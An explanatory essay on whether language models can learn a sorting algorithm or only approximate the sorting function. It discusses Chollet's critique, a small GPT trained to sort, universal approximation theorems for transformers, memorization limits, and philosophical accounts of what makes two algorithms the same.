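# Can a language model learn an algorithm, or only approximate a function? The case of sorting

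## The dispute over whether a network can learn to sort

A sorting algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for putting the items of a list in order. Computer scientists have devised dozens of them, which use different steps and run at different speeds but return the same output for the same input. Given 31, 7, 58, 12, for example, each returns 7, 12, 31, 58. The pairing of every list with its sorted version is a function, and it doesn't specify how to find the output.

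A neural network is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training program adjusts these numbers on examples until the formula's outputs match the desired ones. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that predict text, and some of them can sort a list. People disagree about what such a model has learned. Some think training can build an algorithm into the weights. Others think a network only ever approximates a function, meaning that it gives right or nearly right outputs on lists that resemble its training examples, without following any procedure. Sorting is a convenient test case because anyone can check the answers, and networks small enough to analyze in detail can do it.

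### Chollet's claim

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, stated the sceptical view in May 2017. He wrote in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the Keras Blog, that even learning a sorting algorithm with a deep network is "tremendously difficult". A deep network has many layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it.

Chollet's reason was geometric. A network treats its input as a point in a space of many dimensions, and each layer moves that point by a simple transformation. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. This requires the whole chain of transformations to be smooth. Chollet compared the chain to a person uncrumpling a paper ball one movement at a time, and argued that most programs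 do not fit this form. For most tasks, he argued, either no network of practical size computes the answer, or one exists but training cannot find it. These are separate objections, because a proof that some setting of the weights sorts lists would not show that training ever reaches that setting.

The 2017 post also ruled out a network that reads a product manager's description of some software and produces the code, which coding models now do every day. The post came from Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, whose third edition (2025) keeps the geometric argument but words the sorting example more carefully. In the chapter on the limits of deep learning, Chollet writes that training a network to sort five numbers is "not impossible" with the right architecture, but is "an exercise in frustration". It takes a massive amount of data, the trained model still makes occasional mistakes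 on new numbers, and going from five numbers to ten requires retraining it completely, whereas a few lines of Python can sort lists of any size.

Chollet makes the same case about addition. A transformer, the network type behind current language models, becomes very accurate at addition after training on hundreds of thousands of sums, but it doesn't reach 100%. Chollet takes the remaining errors as a sign that the model interpolates between sums from its training data and has not encoded the rule for carrying digits.

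The claim about effort looks too strong. In one teaching demo, a small model learns to sort six digits after about a minute of training on a laptop. This is an easy case, because the digits run only from 0 to 2 and the 729 possible lists are few enough to memorize. The claim about retraining has a clearer counterexample. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a transformer perfectly sorted 96% of test lists that were ten items longer than its training lists. Occasional mistakes on new numbers are harder to dismiss, and they became the main evidence in an argument over a hobby experiment.

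### A small GPT that sorts

In 2023 Jacob Bayless trained a small GPT, a transformer similar in design to the models behind ChatGPT, to sort random lists of numbers. He was challenging the common criticism that language models are "stochastic parrots" that reproduce statistical patterns without reasoning.

Bayless describes the set-up in *tas_list_sorting*, the page that accompanies the model. The network was trained for about a day on a laptop with one consumer graphics card, using nanoGPT, a free program for training small GPTs. The lists contained whole numbers from 0 to 99, separated by commas. They could be up to 127 tokens long (tokens are the units in which the model reads and writes), or about sixty numbers, since every second token is a comma. The training text contained examples of unsorted and sorted lists, but no description of sorting and no test for whether a list is in order.

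Bayless considered whether the network was a parrot or had learned something like an actual sorting algorithm. A parrot would have picked up regularities of sorted lists, which tend to start near 0, end near 99 and rise in between. Those regularities are enough to produce a list that looks sorted, but not one with the right numbers. Bayless argued that they compress the task far too little for such a small network to get long lists right, and that only something like a sorting algorithm would compress it enough. Repeated numbers make the task harder still, because a model that has just written 99 has to keep count in case the input contains another 99.

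The model also could not have stored the answers for long lists, because there are too many possible lists. Bayless put the chance that a given test list had already appeared in training at less than 10<sup>-70</sup>. The chance is much higher for short lists, since there are only 10,000 lists of two numbers and a day of training can easily cover them.

A list counted as correct only if the whole output was free of errors, and by that standard the finished model succeeded about 90% of the time. That figure understates its accuracy on individual numbers. If errors are independent, a model must get about 99.8% of the numbers right to sort 90% of fifty-number lists perfectly. This strict standard also doesn't show how close a wrong answer came. At one checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training, every output left out exactly one number, so every list counted as a failure,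 just as a string of random numbers would have. Leaving out exactly one number each time looks more like a bug in a procedure than like noise, though one checkpoint is thin evidence.

Bayless concluded that the model had learned an algorithm. In the online discussion that followed, the most persistent critic disagreed, arguing from the definitions of the terms. A function is a mapping between two sets, and an algorithm is a sequence of operations that calculates the function's result. The critic argued that training a model means fitting one function to another, so the fitted function matches the target on some inputs and misses on others, and the errors in Bayless's results should be expected. The critic added that older and simpler methods would work equally well, and that nobody can train an algorithm with a language model.

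The critic also objected that the test was too narrow. Bayless had described the rival hypothesis as a sorting algorithm that would work on any input list, but the lists in the experiment held two-digit numbers and had to fit into a short stretch of text. The critic asked what the model would do with words. Bayless replied that the software would reject letters because it had no tokens for them, and asked whether anyone would expect a different result if the vocabulary had included letters with a defined order. Another participant thought the parrot hypothesis had not been tested fairly, because some well-chosen statistic might compress sorted lists very well without amounting to a sorting algorithm.

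Bayless also argued that a transformer can in principle carry out a sorting program, because people have written such programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The critic dismissed this as an untested idea from a single preprint.

The argument from definitions does not rule out an algorithm, since a Python program that sorts also computes a function, yet it clearly contains an algorithm. The objection about scope is stronger. Within the range of the training data, a slightly faulty algorithm and a very good approximation both give mostly right answers, so a 90% score is not enough to distinguish them. That requires testing the network on unfamiliar lists or examining its internals. Researchers have since done both, and *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (October 2026) describes two algorithms,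 whereas Bayless claimed one.

### How a language model handles a list

To follow that work, a reader needs some idea of how a network turns the input list into the output. Sorting is often used to explain this. Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) describes Brendan Bycroft's animation of every step a GPT with about 85,000 parameters takes to put six letters in alphabetical order. Large models work on the same principles.

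To have Bayless's model sort the list 31, 7, 58, 12, the user supplies the text `(31,7,58,12): [` and the model continues it. A separate piece of software, called a tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an identification number. Here each list entry is one token, and so is each comma. The identification numbers carry no meaning, so the network receives 7 and 12 only as two different symbols and has to learn in training that 7 comes before 12.

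The network then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, which is called next-token prediction. After the opening bracket, a well-trained model gives 7 a probability close to one. The software appends 7 to the text and runs the network again on the result. Repeating this adds a comma, then 12, and so on up to the closing bracket. A teaching guide from Tufts University describes this loop for the decoder-only transformer, the variant that GPT models use. So even a model that outputs only the sorted list can use the part it has already produced as input at each step.

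During training, a program measures how much probability the network gave to the correct token at each position in the text, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise that probability. This rewards correct predictions regardless of how the network computes them.

The network turns each token into a vector, a row of numbers that the layers will modify. It then adds a positional encoding, which gives later layers the token's place in the sequence. The model needs positions to distinguish the input from the output and to find the number it wrote last, even though the four input numbers have the same sorted version whatever their order.

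A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, each position gathers information from other positions. In the token-wise step, a small network processes the vector at each position separately. The stack's output at the final position determines the prediction.

Attention does the work of finding things in a list. Suppose the model has just written 7 and must now locate 12, and leave the commas aside. From the vector at the current position, the layer computes a second vector, the query. From the vector at each position it can draw on, it computes a key. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding up the products gives that position a score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub> into weights:

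w<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>s<sub>n</sub></sup>)

If the scores are 2 for 31, 0 for 7, 1 for 58 and 5 for 12, the weights are about 0.046, 0.006, 0.017 and 0.930. Softmax weights are always positive and add up to one. The layer uses them to average another set of vectors, called values, one from each position. The current position therefore receives mostly information about 12, with a little about the other three numbers.

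A textbook sorting algorithm selects one item and ignores the rest, whereas attention takes a weighted average of the items. As the gaps between the attention scores grow, this average can get arbitrarily close to a single item. The final prediction can still be exactly right, because 12 only has to score higher than the other tokens. Chollet's premise that every step is smooth therefore does not by itself determine what the whole network can do.

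Experimenters test the network on lists that they kept out of training or generated afresh. In the simplest test, these lists have the same lengths and range of numbers as the training lists. If there are enough possible lists, a high score rules out plain memorization, but a network that closely approximates sorting would also score well. A harder test uses lists longer than any in training, and sorting these correctly is called length generalization. The instruction "write the smallest number that is left, and repeat" works for a hundred numbers as well as for four, so a network that follows it should also sort longer lists correctly, unless some other part of the network fails at the greater length. Bayless's model could not be tested this way beyond 127 input tokens, because its window of 256 tokens had to hold both the question and the answer.

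### What "the model sorts" can mean

The word "sorts" itself causes some of the confusion, since a language model can arrive at an ordered list in very different ways.

A language model can compute the order within its weights, writing nothing between the input and the sorted list. For each number, it makes one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Bayless's model works this way, and the theoretical dispute is mostly about this case.

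A language model can also sort by writing out the steps. Given 31, 7, 58, 12, it might swap 31 and 7 to get 7, 31, 58, 12. It leaves 31 and 58 alone, then swaps 58 and 12 to get 7, 31, 12, 58. Starting again from the left, it swaps 31 and 12 to get 7, 12, 31, 58. Because the text holds the intermediate results, the network only has to make one comparison at a time. A reader can follow the algorithm in the text, although the written steps may not match what the network computes internally.

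A model can also write a sorting program, in Python for example, and the interpreter then does the sorting. The model only has to produce correct code, which it may do from memory, since public code contains many sorting programs.

Chollet's comparison mixes these cases, since it sets a network that sorts within its weights against a person who writes a few lines of Python. Any current language model will write those lines on request, but this doesn't show whether it could sort a long list without them. Chollet's book also treats models that search through written reasoning steps as a departure from older networks, so the complaint about five numbers is best read as being about sorting within the weights.

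A survey of forecasts had already listed sorting and writing a sorting program as separate milestones. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). One milestone was to learn to sort lists of numbers much larger than any in the training set, without help on the form of the solution. The median forecast was 6.2 years. Another was to write concise, readable Python for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard fast sorting method. The median forecast for this was 8.2 years, and the description specified code that sorts a list, "rather than just being able to sort lists".

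When Levermore (2023) checked these forecasts, it was harder to judge whether a system had used the required method than whether it had achieved the result. For the large lists, Levermore pointed to a sorting program, not a language model, that had handled up to a billion numbers and ran on average 3.38 times as fast as the standard C++ routine. According to the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, which published the survey, had at first counted both milestones as missed because the questions asked for a certain kind of neural network working in a certain way. Stein-Perlman later deferred to Levermore on the large lists but still held that language models do not count for the sorting milestones.

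The Python milestone allowed the system only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work, but Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had trained on public code that included quicksort. Levermore took the condition to cover what the system is given for the task, not what it trained on, and counted the milestone as met, but admitted to being unsure.

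## What the universal approximation theorems prove

The universal approximation theorems prove that networks of a certain type can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as one likes. People who think that a network can only approximate sorting often appeal to them. The theorems apply when a network sorts within its weights. They guarantee that a network close to the sorting function exists, but they do not establish how a trained network gets its answers.

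### The classical theorem

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?*, credit the classical theorem to George Cybenko (1989) and Kurt Hornik (1991). It concerns a network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output:

f(x) = a<sub>1</sub>σ(w<sub>1</sub>·x + b<sub>1</sub>) + … + a<sub>m</sub>σ(w<sub>m</sub>·x + b<sub>m</sub>)

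Here x is a list of numbers, and each of the m terms is one unit. The a's, w's and b's are the weights, and σ is a fixed curve, such as an S-shaped one that rises from 0 to 1. The theorem applies to any continuous function g on a closed, bounded domain and any tolerance ε greater than zero. For each choice of g and ε, there is a number of units m and a setting of the weights for which f(x) is within ε of g(x) for every x in the domain.

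A function is continuous if small changes in the input produce only small changes in the output. Sorting real numbers is continuous, because if no number in a list changes by more than 0.01, no number in the sorted list does either. A domain is bounded if its inputs stay within fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. The length of the list is also fixed in advance. The network depends on the chosen tolerance, so a tighter tolerance may require a larger network, and the theorem puts no limit on its size.

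Sutherland's lecture notes *Universal Approximation* (2025) prove a simple case that shows where the network's size comes from. Suppose the input x is one number between 0 and 1, and the slope of g is never steeper than M. Sutherland divides the interval into pieces of width ε/M and assigns one unit to each. A unit switches on when x reaches the left end of its piece, and it adds the change in g since the start of the previous piece. The sum is a staircase that stays within ε of g. If M is 1 and ε is 0.01, this takes 100 units, whose weights in effect store 100 values of g and a way to pick the right one.

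With d input numbers, the pieces become boxes. If each box has width δ, there are (1/δ)<sup>d</sup> of them, so the network grows exponentially with the length of the list. Sutherland notes that this growth is unavoidable when approximating arbitrary continuous functions.

### The version for transformers

Yun and colleagues proved that transformers are universal approximators. Their network takes n tokens, each a vector of d numbers, and returns n vectors of the same size. For any continuous function between such sequences on a bounded domain, and any tolerance, some transformer approximates the function to within that tolerance. Universality is less obvious for a transformer because it applies the same weights at every position, and its positions exchange information only through attention, which scores them in pairs.

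Each layer in this proof has only two attention operations, which work with vectors of length one, and a token-wise network with four hidden units. These sizes stay the same for every target function and list length, and only the number of layers grows.

The guarantee is weaker than the classical one in one respect, because the tolerance applies to an error averaged over inputs. Yun and colleagues measure the distance between two functions as

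d<sub>p</sub>(f, g) = ( ∫ ‖f(X) − g(X)‖<sub>p</sub><sup>p</sup> dX )<sup>1/p</sup>

where the integral runs over all input sequences X and p is any number from 1 upwards. A network can therefore be badly wrong on a small part of the domain and still meet the tolerance. The classical theorem excludes this, since its bound holds for every input.

Without positional encodings, shuffling a transformer's inputs shuffles its outputs in the same way. That suits labelling each number with its rank, because the label moves with the number. Writing the list in order is different, because a number's place in the sorted list doesn't depend on where it stood in the input. Yun and colleagues therefore prove two theorems, and only the one with positional encodings covers sorted output. Even that theorem does not strictly cover a GPT like Bayless's, since it concerns a network that receives all the numbers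 and returns the whole sorted list in one pass.

### How the proof builds a lookup table

The proof constructs the network explicitly. For example, the input might be a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per token. Dividing this range into 100 intervals of width δ = 0.01 splits the space of all lists into 100<sup>10</sup> cubes. Two lists lie in the same cube if the numbers at each position fall in the same interval. If the cubes are small enough, a continuous function hardly varies within one, so one stored output per cube is a good approximation. The network's first layers process each token separately and round its number down to the bottom of its interval. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99 divided by 100, this rounding doesn't change them.

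Attention layers then compute a unique code for each position in each rounded list. Yun and colleagues illustrate why this is needed with the sentences "I am happy" and "I am Bob". The word "I" must get a different code in each, because the correct output at that position may depend on the other words. Similarly, the first output in sorting depends on all ten numbers.

The codes come from a shifting operation. In an example with two numbers, ten levels (δ = 0.1) and no positional encodings, there is one attention layer for each level, from the lowest to the highest. Each layer raises any number at its level by 1/δ times the difference between the largest and smallest numbers currently in the list. If the list is 0.2, 0.5, the layer for 0.2 adds 10 × 0.3 to 0.2, which makes it 3.2. The largest number is now 3.2 and the smallest is 0.5, so the layer for 0.5 adds 10 × 2.7 to 0.5, which makes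 it 27.5. A final attention layer adds 1,000 times the largest number to both, so the code for 0.2 is 27,503.2 and the code for 0.5 is 27,527.5. If the list is 0.2, 0.6, the codes are 36,604.2 and 36,636.6, so 0.2 has a different code in each list.

The positional encodings make the codes depend on order as well. They add 0 to the first number, 1 to the second, 2 to the third and so on, which turns 0.31, 0.07, 0.58, 0.12 into 0.31, 1.07, 2.58, 3.12. The same shifting operation then gives different codes to different orderings of the same numbers, and two equal numbers become distinct.

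The remaining layers convert codes into outputs. Each checks for one code. If the vector at some position matches that code, the layer replaces the vector with the output stored for that position in that list. Otherwise, it leaves the vector unchanged.

The result is a lookup table. The rounding and the codes are the same for every function the network might approximate, so all the information about sorting is in the stored outputs. Replacing those outputs could give a network that reverses lists, or one that returns ten arbitrary numbers for each list. The attention layers find the largest and smallest numbers, as some sorting algorithms do, but they use them only to compute an identification number for the list, not to put anything in order.

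### The size of the table for ten numbers

For ten numbers at 100 levels each, rounding takes about 1,000 layers and the codes take about 1,000 more. The table itself needs one layer for every position in every list:

n(1/δ)<sup>dn</sup> = 10 × 100<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>21</sup> layers

GPT-3, for comparison, had 96.

A table made only for sorting could be smaller, because all orderings of the same ten numbers share one answer. If order is ignored, there are 109!/(10! × 99!), or about 4.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, different lists. The theorem without positional encodings makes a similar reduction, to roughly 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> layers. However, its construction returns zeros whenever two numbers in a list fall in the same interval. The proof still holds because such lists become negligible as the intervals shrink, but with ten numbers and 100 levels they make up 37% of the total.

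The construction would also fail on ordinary hardware. For ten numbers, the codes in the version with positional encodings are around 10<sup>46</sup>, and the table layers have to distinguish them to within a fraction of δ. That takes more than forty significant digits, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number has about seven.

Yun and colleagues show that this exponential size is unavoidable in the worst case. A function that is merely continuous can take an unrelated value in every cube, and a network that approximates it has to store them all. Sorting is far from the worst case, and a small network can do it exactly. A result in Sutherland's notes explains why. If a computer can work out a yes-or-no function of some bits in at most T steps, then a network of size on the order of T<sup>2</sup> can compute it too. Ten numbers below 100 take up 70 bits, and a sorting program needs few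 steps to sort them, so a small network can compute each bit of the sorted list.

The enormous table therefore comes from one proof, which had to work for every continuous function. A trained network that approximates sorting need not be such a table. The theorem proves that at least one suitable network exists, and others may work differently.

### Can a small model be a table?

Bayless argued that a model as small as his could not have stored its answers, a claim we can check using the theory of memorization. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) explains why a number of parameters proportional to N is enough to store arbitrary values at N points. The network can project the points onto a line so that no two coincide, then fit a piecewise linear function through the N values.

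Some constructions use far fewer parameters, but only by encoding many answers in the digits of each parameter. Wei, Chen and Ma point out in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* that a simple counting argument rules this out when precision is limited. There are 2<sup>N</sup> ways to assign a yes or a no to N inputs. A network whose weights occupy B bits has at most 2<sup>B</sup> settings, so B must be at least N for the network to be able to represent every assignment.

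Bayless trained the model on an RTX 2070, a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, or about 6.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits. There are more than 600 times as many unordered lists of ten numbers as there are bits on the card, so a model that fits on it could not store one arbitrary bit for each list, let alone a sorted list. There are about 4 × 10<sup>44</sup> unordered lists of sixty numbers, which is close to the longest length in the experiment.

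So Bayless was right that the model is not a complete table. To get most long lists right, it must use regularities that hold across many lists. But that doesn't make it a correct sorting algorithm, because a compact rule can still be partly wrong. For example, a model might write the numbers in order but never write the same number more than twice. This rule would take only a few lines of code. It would sort about 99% of random ten-number lists correctly, so it would look almost perfect in tests on short lists. But it would sort only about 21% of fifty-number lists correctly, because long lists more often contain some number three times. We can't use the counting argument to distinguish this rule from full sorting, since both are tiny compared with the table.

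### What the theorems leave out

The universal approximation theorems address whether a large enough network can come close to a given function. Hutter, in *Universality of Neural Networks*, separates this question from how accurate a network of a given size can be and whether a network can fit a finite set of examples exactly. What the theorems leave out matters more than what they guarantee for someone who wants to know what a trained model has learned.

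The universal approximation theorems do not cover training, so they are all compatible with Chollet's objection that gradient descent might never find a sorting network. Sutherland notes that finding the best weights is NP-hard in general, even for a network with a single unit of a common type, so no known method is fast in every case. The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* describes functions that deep networks can express efficiently but do not learn in practice. But neither point confirms Chollet's objection, because the hardness results concern the worst case and small models do learn to sort.

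The theorems also give no guarantee outside the domain. A network that is accurate on lists of ten numbers between 0 and 1 may give any output for a list that contains 1.5. The theorem for transformers without positional encodings does cover such inputs, but only for target functions that are zero outside a bounded region, which sorting is not. Longer lists are also outside the domain, because the theorems use a separate network for each length n. They are therefore consistent with a transformer trained on ten numbers either failing or succeeding on eleven.

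Finally, the theorems require only that a network's outputs be close to those of the target function, and place no condition on how the network computes them. *Universal In-Context Approximation By Prompting Fully Recurrent Models* (Petrov, Lamb and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using networks that process their input one item at a time, with weights that stay fixed while the prompt changes. To approximate a continuous function, the user supplies an input followed by a long prompt that gives the location, width and output value of each cell in a grid. The network checks whether the input lies in each cell and returns the value of the cell that contains it.

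In this design the prompt contains the table and the weights contain a short program for searching it, whereas in the construction by Yun and colleagues the weights contain the table. The two networks could approximate the same function equally well, so they would be equivalent under a theorem about the distance between outputs. Approximation can still require a very long prompt. Petrov and colleagues cite an earlier construction for transformers in which the length of the prompt grows in proportion to ε<sup>−28</sup> when each token is a single number, so reducing the error ε to a tenth of its size would make the prompt 10<sup>28</sup> times as long.

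### Adding a requirement on the number of examples

Wei and colleagues tried to make approximation theory more relevant to learning. In the classical definition, a family of networks approximates a target function if some member of the family has an average error of at most ε. They propose a stricter definition, statistically meaningful approximation, which concerns the network in the family that minimizes a chosen training objective on n randomly drawn examples. With a probability of at least 99%, this network must have an average error of at most ε on new inputs from the same source. The number n is the sample complexity.

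An arbitrary table cannot satisfy this definition with few examples. If the answers are unrelated, the ones in the training set carry no information about the rest, so n has to be nearly as large as the table. A function with a compact description can do much better, and Wei and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, which compute an answer by combining bits through simple AND, OR and NOT gates. If a circuit has s gates, then networks of width w and depth d can approximate it in the stricter sense with a number of examples on the order of

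poly(s) × log(wd) / ε<sup>2</sup>

where poly(s) is some fixed power of s and the formula leaves out smaller logarithmic factors. The number depends on the size of the circuit and hardly at all on the size of the network. Making the network a thousand times wider than necessary adds only a little to the examples required, even though a network that wide has far more room for memorizing.

A circuit with a few thousand gates can sort ten numbers below 100. The theorem deals with one output bit at a time, so producing a sorted list would take 70 such networks, one for each bit. The number of training examples needed would depend on the number of gates, not on the 100<sup>10</sup> possible lists. Wei and colleagues prove a related result for transformers that simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for up to T steps. The number of examples needed there grows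 with a power of log T, so a much longer computation needs only slightly more data.

These results undermine the idea that a network must see nearly every list before it can sort new ones, but they don't guarantee that a network trained in practice will learn to sort. The objective in the proofs favors networks whose answers stay the same when the weights change slightly, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing it exactly is computationally intractable. Gradient descent on an ordinary objective might find a different network. The error bound also covers only inputs from the same source as the training examples, so it doesn't apply to lists longer than those in training. Although the proofs build networks that imitate a circuit gate by gate, the network that minimizes the objective could reach the same answers in another way.

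### Function approximation or a search for programs

The theorems are compatible with two different descriptions of deep learning. One treats a trained model as a function approximator. Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, recommends this as a "least commitment" metaphor because it implies little about the process inside the model. A prompt such as "sort this list" picks out one of the many functions a language model can approximate, and an evaluator can then compare the function the model computes with the one the user had in mind. Schlangen treats it as a separate question whether the model gets its answers by memorizing, by interpolating between training examples or by generalizing. In this sense, it's correct to call a sorting model a function approximator even if it sorts by running an algorithm.

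Others use the phrase to make a stronger claim. Like Chollet, they think a model interpolates between its training examples. This claim helps correct language that makes training sound like raising an animal, but universality isn't enough to support it. Linear interpolation, which stores a function's values at chosen points and draws straight lines between them, is also universal. Sutherland observes that decision trees are too, and Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials are.

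All of these methods can match the sorting function to any desired accuracy on a bounded domain, given enough stored values, branches or terms. But if they were fitted to the same thousand sorted lists, they would give very different answers on new ones. Universality can't explain why one method generalizes better than another, since they all have it, and it can't show that a transformer merely interpolates.

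The rival description is that deep learning amounts to a search for programs. Its supporters, many of whom study the internals of trained networks, think that gradient descent tends to find compact procedures made of simple, reusable steps. They start from the calculation above. If the functions that matter in practice were arbitrary, networks of practical size could not represent them, so those functions must have some structure that lets smaller networks represent them. Composition is a natural candidate. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* lists many functions that deep networks can represent with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones, and notes that these functions tend to break down into sequential or modular parts. A deep network can compute its answer in several steps, while a shallow one has to produce it in a single step, much as a lookup table does.

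The best-known direct evidence comes from a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. The network saw about 30% of the possible pairs in training and soon got all of them right, but it did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Around the same time, the weights developed a new structure that represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining angles. The network fitted its training pairs almost perfectly before and after the change, so no one could have told from its training score that a procedure had replaced memorized answers.

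That network shows that gradient descent can find an algorithm, but not that it usually does. Researchers have explained few networks so clearly, and those few tend to be small or to work under unusual constraints. Supporters of the program view reply that current tools may be too crude to find the programs in larger networks, which is possible but hard to test. The view also needs a definition of simplicity that predicts what training will find, and nobody has a satisfactory one. A very short program can decide whether a few particular bits in a long string contain an odd number of ones, yet the task is notoriously hard for networks to learn from examples, especially when some of the answers are wrong. Sorting also has short programs, so their brevity alone doesn't settle whether a model has found one.

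## What separates an algorithm from the function it computes

Asking whether a trained model has learned a sorting program assumes that a program is more than its outputs. Running two standard sorting algorithms on the same list shows what else a program includes.

### Two ways to sort four numbers

Selection sort looks through the list for the smallest number, writes it down, and repeats this with the numbers that remain. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Given 31, 7, 58, 12, they make these comparisons:

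| Comparison | Selection sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 and 7: smallest so far is 7 | 31 and 7: left half becomes 7, 31 |
| 2 | 7 and 58: smallest so far is 7 | 58 and 12: right half becomes 12, 58 |
| 3 | 7 and 12: write 7 | 7 and 12: write 7 |
| 4 | 31 and 58: smallest so far is 31 | 31 and 12: write 12 |
| 5 | 31 and 12: write 12 | 31 and 58: write 31, then 58 |
| 6 | 31 and 58: write 31, then 58 | (already finished) |

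Given the same list, selection sort and merge sort both return 7, 12, 31, 58, but they make different comparisons. Selection sort compares 31 with 58 twice, because it keeps no record of earlier comparisons, and it never compares 12 with 58. Merge sort never compares 7 with 58. After two comparisons, merge sort has two sorted pairs, while selection sort has only found the smallest number so far.

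The difference in the number of comparisons grows with the length of the list. Selection sort needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n numbers, whereas merge sort needs at most n log<sub>2</sub> n when n is a power of two. For 1,024 numbers, selection sort needs 523,776 comparisons and merge sort at most 10,240. These counts are properties of the algorithms, since the sorting function itself involves no comparisons and takes no time. *What is an algorithm?* (Gurevich, 2011) gives another example. A Turing machine with a single tape, even a multidimensional one, needs on the order of n<sup>2</sup>/log n steps to check whether a text of n letters reads the same backwards. A machine with two one-dimensional tapes gives the same answers in a number of steps proportional to n.

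### Equations or machines

Computer scientists agree that an algorithm is more than its function, but not on what else it is. Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, identifies an algorithm with a system of recursive equations, which define a function in terms of its own values on other inputs. For merge sort, the main equation is

sort(u) = merge(sort(h<sub>1</sub>(u)), sort(h<sub>2</sub>(u)))

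where h<sub>1</sub>(u) and h<sub>2</sub>(u) are the two halves of the list u. A list with at most one item is its own sorted version. A second equation defines merge(v, w): compare the first items of v and w, write the smaller, and merge what is left. If either list is empty, the result is the other list.

Moschovakis argues that no machine faithfully models merge sort. A machine goes through a definite series of states, so different machines may sort the left half first, the right half first, or both at once. Calling these machines the same algorithm because they all implement merge sort would be circular. Picking one as the real merge sort doesn't help, because the proof of the n log<sub>2</sub> n limit uses only merge sort's equations and covers all the machines. Moschovakis concludes that the equations determine the algorithm and machines merely implement it.

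Blass and Gurevich (2002), in *Algorithms vs. Machines*, reply that the equations alone are only a specification, and that an algorithm also needs instructions for using them. A program could sort the list by another method, such as quicksort, and then check that the result satisfies the main equation. Or it could sort every possible list of length one, then every list of length two, and so on up to the length it needs, each time merging shorter lists it has already sorted. This second program splits and merges, but it makes far more than n log<sub>2</sub> n comparisons.

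They also describe a machine that leaves the order open. It is an abstract state machine, a formal model whose steps can be as large or as small as the algorithm requires. Every call to sort or merge creates a new agent, which reports its result to the agent that called it. The agents for the two halves can work in either order or at the same time, so a single machine covers all the variants that troubled Moschovakis. The disagreement is partly about words, since Moschovakis would probably use "implementation" for what Blass and Gurevich call an algorithm.

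On either view, a transformer could count as running merge sort without following the order of steps in a textbook program. But the reply by Blass and Gurevich also shows a problem with using the main equation as a test. The equation is a fact about sorted lists, so it holds for any network that sorts perfectly, including one that runs selection sort. Checking it on a network's outputs therefore doesn't show how the network sorts.

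### When are two algorithms the same?

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no such definition exists. In one of their examples, Blass alphabetizes exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion sort (placing each paper where it belongs among those already in order), and merging the stacks in pairs. This is merge sort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. A slight change in stack size hardly seems to make a new algorithm, yet enough slight changes turn merge sort into insertion sort. A precise definition would have to pick a stack size at which one algorithm becomes another, and any choice would be arbitrary.

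The contrast between a procedure and a lookup table has the same problem. Blass and colleagues describe a program that asks six yes-or-no questions from a tree of 63, using each answer to choose the next question. Another program collects all 63 answers first and finds the output in a table with 2<sup>63</sup> rows. Between them lie programs that collect the first k answers, use a table with 2<sup>k</sup> rows, and ask any remaining questions one at a time. No value of k clearly marks where the procedure becomes a table. A trained network could also lie in between, with stored answers for some parts of the task and a general rule for others.

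Blass and colleagues conclude that what counts as the same algorithm depends on the purpose. Two programs that differ only in memory use may be different algorithms to someone programming a phone and the same one to someone with a large computer. So the question "which algorithm does this network run?" has no answer until someone says which differences matter. For predicting whether a network will sort longer lists, it matters a great deal whether the network has a separate rule for each length, but not which half of the list it handles first.

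Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. A chain of rewrites can turn one program into another, where each rewrite is a general rule that never changes what any program computes. The distance is the complexity of the most complex rewrite in the chain, minimized over all possible chains. Doubrovinski also proves that no computer program can estimate this distance, even roughly, for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, such as sorting. The distance therefore offers no practical way to measure how far a network is from merge sort.

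### Does approximation rule out an algorithm?

A model that only approximates sorting still runs an algorithm, because "approximates" describes its results and an algorithm is a method. Once training has fixed the weights, running the network is a step-by-step procedure that a person with enough time could carry out with pencil and paper. If the rules for rounding and for picking the token are also fixed, the same input always produces the same output.

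The network therefore computes some function exactly. Saying that it approximates sorting only compares that function with the sorting function. A merge sort program with a bug that sometimes drops the last number also approximates sorting, but it still contains an algorithm. So the errors of Bayless's model do not support the conclusion his critic in the online discussion drew from them. The open questions are whether the network's function is sorting, and for which inputs.

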